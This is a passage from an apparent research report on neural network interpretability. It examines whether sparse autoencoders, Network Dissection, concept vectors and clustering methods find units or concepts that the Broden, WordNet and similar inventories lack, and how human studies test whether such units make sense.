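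A larger difficulty is that the features depend on the size of the autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the method finds a "canonical" set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken into smaller parts. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

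To test whether a smaller autoencoder's features were complete, researchers moved features into it from a larger one. If it then reproduced the model's activations more accurately, the added features carried information it had lacked. In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest autoencoder, including one for the phrase "make sure".

To test whether features have parts, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the features of a large one. It rewrote each feature as a combination of simpler ones, about four on average. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.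 The parts explained about 55% of the variation among the features.

The researchers explain the splitting with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder can describe a blue square with one feature for "blue" and one for "square", so three colours and three shapes need six features. A larger autoencoder can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one active feature per picture. Because training rewards using few features at a time, the larger autoencoder may learn a "blue square" feature even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

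These results count against a single correct list of categories. They give much less support to the view that a unit may hold a category without a word, because "Einstein", "scientist" and "Germany" all have names. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small language models, did not include the largest autoencoders, and remain unsure whether canonical features exist.

Peng and colleagues argue that they might. They assume that a model's vector for a text *x* is a sum of a few basic, or "atomic", directions:

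$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is a direction, $z_i(x)$ is how strongly text $x$ has the matching feature, and at most *K* of the *M* features are active for any text. They prove that if the texts cover enough combinations of features, any set of fewer than *M* directions that describes every text exactly must use at least 2*K* directions for some texts. This is a little like replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with the invented word "sidewalktree", which saves a word but makes it harder to mention a tree with no sidewalk.

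The theory predicts that larger autoencoders keep the most common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on the two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger autoencoder, up to one with 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The median overlap was 1% for principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions.

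They also traced a polysemantic feature to simpler ones. In the autoencoder with 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy and film franchise. The largest autoencoder had separate features for these. Some features that seem to have no single category may therefore result from an autoencoder that is too small.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Leask and colleagues found that many features change with size, and Peng and colleagues found that most but not all persist. The studies also tested different kinds of model. Leask and colleagues used the internal activations of language models, while Peng and colleagues used vectors for whole texts and propose testing internal activations next. Peng and colleagues' results fit the theory of atomic features without proving it, since similar methods could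 find the same convenient directions even if the model had no basic ones.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Single directions may be a poor fit for some concepts. Temperature, colour and age vary continuously, and the days of the week form a cycle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations for such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B lie along curves and surfaces. Colours form a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. This arrangement affects what the model writes: when the researchers moved the activations gradually from the usual position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the model's predictions shifted smoothly too.

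An autoencoder could represent such a surface with a few features that are always active together, like the coordinates on a map. Bhalla and colleagues tested five common designs, and all of them used many overlapping features, most of which responded to a limited part of the surface. On the surface for calendar years, some features responded to years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade. A person who examined just one of these features might see a strange set of years with nothing in common, even though the group represents an ordinary concept, the year.

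Broden's colours raise a similar problem. If a network represents colour as a continuous surface, a unit may respond to a patch that crosses the border between blue and green. The patch has no common name in English and might have none in any other language. But it is part of a range that people already understand, so calling it a wordless category would be misleading. A few numbers for hue and lightness would describe it better than a new word.

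To find features that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones are active at the same time. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. It gives each combination *s* of active and inactive features a probability $p(s)$, defined by its logarithm:

$$\ln p(s) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j - \ln Z$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features *i* and *j*. A positive link means they tend to be active together. A strongly negative link means they tend not to be, which is often the case for features that represent different parts of the same surface. Both kinds of link are signs that the features belong to one group.

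The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific writing. People can describe this concept in a phrase, but a list of nouns would probably omit it. Bhalla and colleagues warn that features with mixed responses make the grouping unreliable. Peng and colleagues argue that simple features that tend to occur together can also produce the curves, so curved surfaces do not rule out atomic features.

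### Telling the explanations apart for one unit

All these studies of features used language models, and none examined the units that Network Dissection leaves unlabelled. Their methods still suggest checks that a researcher could run on those units.

If a unit holds a single category that has no name, people should be able to learn that category from examples, as they did with AlphaZero's concepts. But people can also memorise a list of examples, so the test has to include a kind of object they haven't been shown. Suppose an unlabelled unit responds to certain pictures of baskets, fences and knitted clothes. The researcher could show people baskets and fences that activate the unit and some that don't, then ask them to predict which knitted clothes also activate it. If they succeed, the pictures share a property that people can grasp, perhaps a kind of woven pattern. If they fail, the unit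 may respond to unrelated things or to one property that people cannot perceive, and failure alone would not show which.

The researcher could also check how the unit's response splits in sparse autoencoders of several sizes. A split alone does not show that the unit lacks a single category, because the Einstein feature also splits, into "scientist", "famous" and "German-born", which together describe one person. A unit is polysemantic if its parts are alternatives, as in the "transform" feature, which either a film franchise or an electrical device can activate. If the unit's response stays whole at every size and in autoencoders trained on different data, a single category becomes more likely.

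Removing the unit gives evidence about its function. If the unit represents one category, the resulting errors should involve inputs that share the unnamed property. Errors scattered over unrelated inputs would suggest that the unit is polysemantic. If nothing changes, other units may serve the same function, so the researcher would also need to remove units with similar activations before concluding that the network does not use the category.

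A unit that covers part of a curved surface could pass all of these tests and look like a category without a word. The researcher would have to check whether neighbouring units respond to slightly lighter, darker, earlier or later versions of the same thing. If they do, the quantity that varies across the group needs a name, and it may already have one.

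## When a mismatch leaves a unit unlabelled and when it is given the nearest English word

A unit that responds to a category missing from Broden can still get a label, because Network Dissection compares every unit with every concept on the list and may find enough overlap with one of them. Researchers who look for unlisted categories only among the unlabelled units will miss these cases. The published formula and threshold are enough to work out which mismatches lead to a label.

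### Four kinds of mismatch

As a hypothetical example, suppose the probe dataset has 1,000,000 locations. A unit counts as on at the 0.5% of locations where it is most active, so its mask covers 5,000 of them. The example ignores the rule that restricts the sums to images with labels of the same type.

| Where the unit is active | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only on pale blue, inside a "blue" class of 50,000 locations | 5,000 / 50,000 = 0.10 | "blue" |
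| Only inside a class of 150,000 locations | 5,000 / 150,000 = 0.033 | No label |
| Evenly over 12 classes of 5,000 locations each | 1 / 23 = 0.043 | One of the 12 names |
| Evenly over 13 classes of 5,000 locations each | 1 / 25 = 0.040 | No label |
| Only in regions that nobody annotated | 0 | No label |

A unit that responds only to pale blue, which Russian speakers call *goluboy*, is labelled a "blue" detector. Its score doesn't show that the name is too broad, because a unit that responded to every shade of blue would also have a mask of 5,000 locations and could not score above 0.10 either. The pale blue unit might not even be named after a colour. If 4,500 of its locations lay in a "sky" class of 30,000, its IoU for "sky" would be 4,500 / 30,500, or about 0.15, and it would be labelled a sky detector.

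A unit confined to a single class stays unlabelled only if the class covers at least 125,000 locations, or 12.5% of the dataset. Few colours are likely to be that common. Broden gives every pixel one of 11 colour labels, so a colour covers about 9% on average. A unit confined to a colour of that size would score 0.055.

When a category is spread evenly over *k* classes of 5,000 locations each, the unit shares 5,000/*k* locations with each class:

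$$IoU = \frac{5000/k}{5000 + 5000 - 5000/k} = \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

Suppose an inventory had classes of this size for fingers and toes. A unit that responded to both, like the Spanish word *dedo*, would score 1/3 with each and get one of the two names. The best "train" unit in ResNet scores 0.293, so a unit with the wrong name can outscore a good match. A unit spread evenly over 13 such classes has an IoU of exactly 0.04 with each, which does not exceed the threshold, so it gets no name. The limit is lower for larger classes. If each class covers 20,000 locations, a unit spread over five of them still gets a name, but a unit spread over six does not. The score is the same whether the classes form one category that English divides or have nothing in common, so it cannot distinguish a unit for a coherent category from a polysemantic one.

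The zero in the table's last row holds only for objects, parts and materials. A region that no annotator outlined still has a colour. If the things in these regions come in all colours, the unit's IoU with each colour is about 0.005 and the unit stays unlabelled. If they are all green, the unit may be labelled a "green" detector. Scene labels cover whole images, so a unit that responds to an unannotated object found only in kitchens could be labelled a "kitchen" detector.

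The example leaves out the rule that excludes images without labels for the category being scored, which makes a unit more likely to be named. An image without texture labels has no pixels in any texture class, so excluding it can only shrink the union of the unit's active area and the texture's area. Suppose only 200 of a unit's 5,000 active locations lie in images with texture labels, all of them inside a texture class of 3,000. The IoU is 200 / 3,000, or 0.067, with the rule and 200 / 7,800, or 0.026, without it. The rule can therefore make the unit a texture detector although 96% of its activity is in images without texture labels.

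A unit is therefore likely to get a misleading name when its category lies inside one class of moderate size or is divided among a few. It is likely to stay unlabelled when the class containing its category is very common, when the category is scattered over many classes, or when annotators skipped the category and it has no typical colour or scene. Units for *goluboy* and *dedo* would both get names. If some units follow the boundaries of another language, many of them should have labels, so the number of unlabelled units is a poor measure of how common such units are.

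### Misleading names in published results

Bau and colleagues report two such units in GoogLeNet, one that responds to both horses and dogs and another that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. They list both among the best matches for named concepts and describe them as responding to generalisations of those concepts. The response of the horse-and-dog unit is split between two English classes, but the IoU cannot show whether the unit represents a single category, such as four-legged animals of a certain build.

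People and Network Dissection also gave different names to the same units. In the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places, people described one unit as a window detector, but its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered". They described another as responding to horizontal lines, and its best match was "crosswalk". A façade with rows of windows looks chequered, and a crosswalk consists of parallel lines, so in both cases the label and the description fit many of the same pictures. Broden has labels for windows, so a missing label does not explain the disagreement over that unit.

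For the units in this layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 82% of the descriptions written by other people but only 59% of the labels from Network Dissection. A label from the list can therefore describe a unit poorly even when people understand the unit. Some of the rejected labels may have failed because of coarse activation maps or poor annotations, so the rejection rate does not measure how many units respond to categories outside the list.

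### The same units with two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the same layer of a network twice, first with the names and pictures in ADE20k and then with those in Pascal. Of the layer's 512 units, 123 passed the 0.04 threshold for a label with both datasets. The other 389 had no label from at least one dataset.

Of the 123 units, 60 received very different labels according to the main text and 69 according to the appendix. These counts exclude related labels, since the researchers treated "plant" and "potted plant" as similar, and even "runway" and "airplane". ADE20k gave seven units, including unit 239, the label "pool table". With Pascal, each of the seven had a different label: airplane, ceiling, horse (unit 239), food, bird, motorbike and television. Conversely, Pascal gave the label "bus" to units that ADE20k matched to bookcases, fields, tents and bridges.

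The scores do not show which label is better. Unit 239 scored higher as a horse detector, but unit 446 scored higher as a pool-table detector (0.193) than as a television detector (0.086). A researcher with only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt either result.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic units do not explain the result. If they did, unit 239 would respond to both horses and pool tables, and each dataset would reveal one of these responses. But only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of the concepts they were labelled with.

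The check is weaker when a concept is rare in one of the datasets. Dogs are in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If they fill a tenth of each such image, they cover 1.2% of the pixels in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE20k. A unit that is active at 0.5% of the pixels in each dataset and picks out a third of the dog pixels would score about 0.31 for "dog" in Pascal but only 0.03 in ADE20k. It would pass the threshold only in Pascal, despite picking out the same share of dog pixels in both. A unit can therefore score low because the concept is rare, and some of the other 62 units may still be polysemantic.

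The relabelled units might also each respond to a single category that neither dataset names, so that both labels are only the nearest available words. The experiment cannot confirm this, because two misleading labels do not identify what a unit responds to. It does show that a label from one dataset is weak evidence that the unit detects that category, since about half of these labels changed completely with another set of annotated photographs.

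Network Dissection gave one unit two names, and concept activation vectors also varied even when the word stayed the same. A concept's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.078 according to the main text, although a table gives 0.087. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock". Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors for "rock" were no more alike than random directions.

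Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how well the pictures in each dataset represent what the network learned. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. Although the retrained layer could use all the activations, not only those connected with labelled concepts, it reproduced just 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network an explanation based on each dataset can cover. Adding words to the inventory without changing the photographs would not raise these limits.

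### Starting from a concept instead of a unit

TCAV and probing test the concepts researchers supply. If their list has "blue" but not "pale blue", nobody trains a vector for pale blue, and the results contain no unlabelled item to show that a concept is missing.

A category on the list can also score well because it partly overlaps with one that is not. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured their vectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%, and their average was over 85%. Suppose a direction responds only to pale blue, and 70% of the "blue" pictures contain pale blue. It ranks those pictures above every picture without blue and is no better than chance on the rest:

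$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

The direction would reach an AUC of 85% for "blue" while missing three in ten of the blue pictures. Their vectors may not have behaved this way, but such a score is consistent with it. A researcher could check whether the missed pictures have something in common, such as a darker shade.

The same study used a simple regression to reproduce a network's predictions from the concepts labelled in each picture. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard in ADE20k, but plaything and road in Pascal. The regression could use only the concepts in each dataset, so the Pascal explanation may reflect the available labels more than how the network recognises a hockey arena.

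Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a 2018 method by Bolei Zhou and others, also starts from Broden's concepts but keeps a remainder. It takes the weights that a network's last layer uses to score a class and approximates them with a sum of concept vectors. The formula, as given by Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, is:

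$$w_t = \sum_{k} \alpha_t^k u_k + r_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights for class *t*, $u_k$ is the vector for concept *k*, and $\alpha_t^k$ is how much of that vector the explanation uses. The residue $r_t$ is the part of $w_t$ that the chosen concepts do not account for. Multiplying both sides by a picture's activations splits the class score into a contribution from each concept and one from the residue.

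A large residue indicates that the concepts leave out something that affects the decision. The residue is closer to an unlabelled unit than anything in TCAV, but it belongs to a class, not a unit. It could combine several unnamed categories, or parts of concepts whose vectors fit badly.

A small residue would not prove that the named concepts are the right ones, because the method can use any vector that helps the sum. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the five most important concepts for "physics lab" included "bicycle" and "sewing machine". They trained linear classifiers to recognise the concepts and compared the classifiers' scores with the network's own score for each class. They used normalised average precision, which corrects for how common each concept or class is. The network scored 17.1% for "physics lab", while the classifiers scored 1.7% for "bicycle" and 1.5% for "sewing machine".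 The network is unlikely to recognise a physics lab by first recognising objects that are much harder to detect. The vectors may instead pick up some property of laboratory equipment for which Broden has no better word.

Network Dissection may give a unit the name of a nearby concept, and a probe for that concept may succeed by using a direction that covers only part of it. If Network Dissection labels a unit "blue" and a probe for blue also succeeds, the unit and the probe's direction may still both represent only pale blue.

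### How papers describe units without a match

In 2017 Bau and colleagues warned that a unit could match an understandable concept that Broden lacks. Four papers from 2021 and 2022 use the same procedure and describe its results differently. They are too few to show how the field writes about unlabelled units, but the differences affect what a reader would conclude.

The 2017 paper uses "interpretable" in two senses. In the test with human raters, a unit is interpretable if people can describe it consistently. When the researchers compare networks, a layer's interpretability is the number of different Broden concepts that its units match. A unit that people describe consistently can therefore add nothing to its layer's count.

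Godfrey and colleagues call the units that exceed the threshold "interpretable units", which suggests that the rest are not interpretable. They explain that Network Dissection uses predefined concepts, but they don't repeat the warning about missing concepts in their description of the method or their section on limitations. They found that rotation increased the number of interpretable units in ConvNeXt, which strictly means that more units matched a concept in Broden.

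Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, define a layer's interpretability as the number of different categories assigned to its units. Unmatched units are left unnamed and, like duplicates, do not add to the count. In the last convolutional layer of a standard AlexNet trained on places, they found 54 unique detectors. The layer has 256 units, so the other 202 either repeat one of the 54 concepts or match nothing, and the count does not show how many fall into each group.

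This matters for their study because they propose a training method to make units more interpretable. The method encourages groups of units to be active in the same regions of an image, without specifying which concepts they should learn. They say it can capture "arbitrary concepts", and it raised the number of unique detectors in that layer from 54 to 75. But the score counts only concepts in Broden, so it would have been no higher if the training had also produced groups for categories that Broden lacks.

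A separate test with artificial pictures of squares, circles and triangles in three colours avoids much of this problem. Its 15 concepts are the three shapes, the three colours and the nine combinations. A small network trained only to detect squares had units that matched 10 of these concepts with ordinary training and 14 with the new method. Because the researchers created the pictures, they knew that the list covered every shape and colour. If a concept was missing from the results, it was therefore because no unit matched it well. An unmatched unit could still have responded to something else, such as an edge or a corner.

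Every unit is on at the same share of locations, so an unlabelled unit is just as active as the others, but its activity does not match a concept on the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues make such a unit sound inactive by describing the threshold as a way to identify "highly activated neurons". However, their paper comes closest of the four to repeating the original warning. They point out that the set of labelled concepts is finite, and they quantify this point with upper limits of 63.7% and 75.7%.

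Chormai and colleagues removed the threshold, so that "each filter is associated to a concept" (a filter is a unit in this report's terms). They had a practical reason, which was to divide all of a layer's units into groups and compare these with groups found by their own method. They also published the number of different concepts with and without the threshold for two versions of VGG-16. In the version from the software library TorchVision, the results were:

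| Layer | Concepts with the 0.04 threshold | Concepts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the fourth block | 51 | 114 |
| Last layer of the fifth block | 96 | 144 |

Without the threshold, a unit that would have been unlabelled gets the nearest name in Broden, however poor the match. More than half of the concepts in the earlier layer appear only because these weak matches count. In the later layer, scene labels rise from 11 to 31, while texture labels rise only from 24 to 29.

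The comparison gives some idea of how useful these groups are. Chormai and colleagues used four groups of units to explain each prediction and removed the patches of the picture that each group marked as most relevant. If the groups separate the evidence well, the class score should fall quickly, so lower results are better. They ran this test in the earlier layer and used two ways of calculating relevance:

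| Groups | Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 4.07 | 2.96 |
| Units grouped by Broden concept | 3.36 | 3.30 |
| Directions found by their method | 2.81 | 2.52 |

The Broden groups did better than random directions with one calculation and worse with the other. The random groups together covered the whole layer, while each Broden group contained only the units for one concept, so the comparison doesn't test the names alone. Still, directions chosen without any labels did best with both calculations. A researcher who wants to know what the network relies on may therefore do better to find the directions first and then look for words to describe them.

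## Whether units and clusters outside the inventories make sense to people

Researchers can check whether a unit makes sense to people without using a concept inventory. They show people images that activate the unit and ask what the images have in common, or whether another image belongs with them. The same approach works for clusters, which are groups of words or image regions that produce similar activations in a network. If people understand a unit or cluster that matches nothing in the inventory, the inventory may lack a concept that people recognise. But people also find patterns in collections that have none, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well a study guards against that.

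### Free descriptions of AlexNet's units

Bau and colleagues compared Network Dissection's labels with human descriptions collected for an earlier paper, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the active regions picked out. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The researchers had workers use their own words because a dictionary might have kept them from naming an interesting property. To catch careless work, the researchers included three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as exceptions.

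In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the 60 images. The study also gives a reason to expect that some themes will lack ready names. People name the mouth, eyes and nose because of their functions, but other parts of a face might be more useful for recognising it.

For the comparison with Network Dissection, three people described each unit. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common description, or the most confident one if the three disagreed, and asked raters whether it was valid. A unit counted as interpretable if its description passed. Raters then voted on the human descriptions and Network Dissection's labels without knowing which was which. The percentages are average shares of yes votes, for an AlexNet trained to recognise places:

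| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions | Network Dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The gap is widest in the first layer, where nearly all the interpretable units respond to colours or textures. In the last layer, the gap depends on the type of concept. Human descriptions scored 90% for the 114 object units, while Network Dissection's labels scored 75%. For the 23 texture units, the figures were 96% and 39%. For the 21 scene units, the labels scored slightly higher than the human descriptions, at 86% against 81%. Broden has hundreds of objects and scenes but only 47 textures, so a shortage of texture words could explain this pattern. Some texture labels may also replace an object name, as when Network Dissection labelled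 a window detector "chequered".

But the votes probably exaggerate Broden's shortage of suitable names. The comparison includes only units whose human description had passed an earlier vote, which gave those descriptions an advantage. Raters also judged each label by the 15 patches that activated the unit most, while Network Dissection had chosen it by its overlap with the unit's activations across the whole dataset, so a label could fit the unit's other responses better than it fits those patches.

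The votes also do not show how many unlabelled units make sense to people, because the published table does not separate units above the 0.04 threshold from units below it. In the last layer, 62 units had no description that raters accepted, but some of those may still have matched a concept in Broden. A direct test would be to collect descriptions of the unlabelled units alone and compare how often raters accept them with how often they accept descriptions of labelled units.

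### Clusters of words in BERT

Language models allow a similar test with words. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) started with about 210,000 occurrences of words in news articles, leaving out grammatical words such as "the". They recorded BERT's activations for each occurrence, so the same word could appear several times with different vectors. They put each occurrence in its own cluster, then repeatedly merged the two clusters whose union added least to the variation within clusters, until 1,000 clusters remained.

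Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences its words came from, and decided whether it was meaningful. They gave each meaningful cluster either a new name or one already in use. After settling disagreements, the team counted 243 clusters (87.1%) as meaningful. The annotators also judged whether a cluster would still be meaningful if combined with its nearest neighbour in the merging process, and found that 142 of 187 pairs would be. For example, a cluster of US rock bands and a cluster of UK rock bands combine into a cluster of rock bands.

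Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement on the first question with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The observed agreement was 91.7% and kappa was 0.61, which implies that chance would produce about 79% agreement. Chance agreement is so high because the annotators called most clusters meaningful. A kappa of 0.61 conventionally counts as substantial, but Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the final label, not with the other two annotators. The final label depended on all three annotators' answers, so the comparison probably overstates how much the annotators agreed with one another.

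The definition of "meaningful" was also broad enough to include any cluster whose words were similar in meaning, grammar or form, so a set of hyphenated words would pass. The annotators did not judge random groups of words for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those they would have found meaningful.

#### Matching the clusters to existing lists

Dalvi and colleagues then compared all 1,000 clusters with existing lists of categories. A cluster aligned with a category if at least 90% of its word occurrences had that category's label. Parts of speech matched the most clusters (30%), followed by capitalisation (23%). Only 3.9% of clusters aligned with a WordNet category.

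The 90% rule excludes many clusters that a person could easily describe. Suppose a cluster contains 100 names of foods, 60 singular and 40 plural. The part-of-speech list has separate tags for singular and plural nouns, so the cluster aligns with neither. If 85 of the words have WordNet's "food" label and the other 15 have its "plant" label, the cluster doesn't align with WordNet either. Dalvi and colleagues show a real cluster of this kind, with singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones and kept the clusters the same, the share of aligned clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

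The low figure for WordNet probably has other causes too. Many of the clusters consist of names, such as German places or ice hockey teams, and WordNet's makers did not try to cover proper names. A word's WordNet labels also stay the same in every context, while BERT's last layer reflects the sentence around each word. Alignment with WordNet was higher in the earlier layers, where context has less effect.

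Some clusters divided a listed category more finely. BERT had one cluster for decimal numbers used as percentages and another for those used for sums of money. Both align with the tag for cardinal numbers, which does not distinguish them. Other clusters separated land, sea and flying animals, or grouped terms from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. One grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", and the researchers read it as a cluster of feminine roles. They took this as a sign of bias learned from the training data, since the sentences did not say whether the housekeepers were women.

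The annotators' 174 labels include "medical condition", "sea animal", "winter sport" and "baby related". These are ordinary English phrases, so English can describe a cluster even when the inventory lacks it. Such labels fit a gap in the inventory much better than a category that English has no word for.

The annotators did not find the other 36 sampled clusters meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues call a cluster "uninterpretable" when no person can identify the relation between its words, and add that BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot understand. The label therefore means only that a few people found no relation. The clustering program had to assign every word occurrence to one of 1,000 clusters, so some of the 36 may consist of leftovers. The study provides no way to distinguish these from clusters with a relation nobody has noticed.

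#### The same analysis on seven models

In a follow-up, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on seven language models released between 2018 and 2020. They used only automatic matching, without human annotators, and counted a cluster as aligned if it met the 90% rule for any category on any list. Averaged over all layers, the results were:

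| Model | Clusters that align with a listed category |
|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% |
| BERT (cased) | 47.2% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% |
| BERT (uncased) | 50.4% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% |

About half the clusters in a typical English model therefore match something on the combined lists. WordNet matched 11% to 21% of clusters, depending on the model. This is far more than the 3.9% in the earlier study, which applies to one layer of one model.

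A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model's categories are closer to human ones. The multilingual models split words into more and smaller pieces, and many of their clusters, especially in the early layers, contain words that share a string of letters. These strings often have no meaning, but they counted as matches because they were on the lists.

Sajjad and colleagues also examined the clusters that matched none of the listed categories. Many were combinations of these categories, such as the names of countries and other political regions grouped with the related adjectives. A majority could be explained by combining three categories, but three categories cover far more words than one, so some of these explanations may be accidental. Still, the result suggests that many clusters fail to align because they cross the boundaries between categories, not because they contain something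 unfamiliar. Other clusters contained words related in meaning in ways the lists did not capture, and Sajjad and colleagues concluded that describing these would require more detailed annotation or human judgement.

### Image concepts found without labels

TCAV's users have to choose a concept before testing it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that step in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, takes 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The larger segments tend to show whole objects, and the smaller ones parts and textures. ACE resizes every segment, runs it through the network and clusters segments with similar activations. It discards outlying segments and any clusters that appear in too few photographs, then uses TCAV to measure each remaining cluster's importance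 to the class.

The researchers applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, an image classifier from 2015. For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the most important cluster showed players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers then found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected.

In one test of whether ACE's clusters made sense, thirty people saw six images and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for Broden's hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% for guessing. People did about as well with both kinds, but with scores so close to 100%, the test was too easy to show whether one was more coherent than the other.

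In another test, participants chose between four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class of photographs. They picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "person" or "human" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

People were much better at recognising a cluster than at agreeing on a name for it. This supports the idea that a category can be clear to people who would label it differently, but it doesn't show that the category lacks a name. "Person" and "face" are both reasonable answers for a picture of a face, and the instructions allowed only one word. People might have agreed more if they could have used a short phrase.

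The high scores do not apply to everything in the network, because each test covered 15 clusters and ACE had already removed many incoherent segments. Ghorbani and colleagues mention that a few of the remaining clusters seemed incoherent, perhaps because of errors in the method or because images that the network represents similarly do not look similar to people. ACE also found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all important for the same class. Broden-style labelling would merge these under "sea", and the researchers could not say whether the network treats them differently.

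### Predicting a unit's response

A participant can show an understanding of a unit without describing it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a prediction task that Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, and on the other, nine with the lowest activations. In the middle were two new images, one from each extreme, and participants chose the one that belonged with the strongly activating set. They saw no label and did not need to know what a unit was. Guessing would be right half the time.

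The researchers tested 767 randomly selected units from nine networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and vision transformers. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 76,000 of their responses passed the quality checks. Participants were right about 80% of the time on average when the examples were real photographs, and less often when the examples were images made by feature visualisation. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict than those in GoogLeNet, from 2014.

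This is stronger evidence than a free description, because participants can give wrong answers. It also covers units that have no name in an inventory. But an average of 80% could include some units that people understand very well and others that they hardly understand, and the researchers did find large differences between units in the same network.

Participants can also succeed for the wrong reason. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably all show birds, so a participant who thinks it responds to birds, beaks or blue sky could still choose correctly. The task tests whether people can use a pattern in the images, which may not be the property that activates the unit.

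The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same examples but chose new images that activated the unit less extremely. Accuracy fell sharply even with images at the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more than 99% of images did, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With feature visualisations as examples, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of strong responses, so the researchers thought it unlikely that the harder images involved a different kind of behaviour. People may therefore find a clear theme in a unit's top images and still have little idea how it responds to other images.

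### Later tests

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human judgement. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes such measures, including one for how clearly a set of examples shares a theme and one for whether the set contains several distinct themes. The project included user studies to check the measures against people's perceptions.

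Recent work also applies label-free tests to language models and sparse autoencoders. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people recruited through the website Prolific looked at sets of four highlighted passages and picked the one that did not express the same concept as the others. They also rated concepts for clarity and consistency, but they saw a written summary beside the examples. The summary may have suggested a meaning they would not have found themselves, so the odd-one-out test is the better check.

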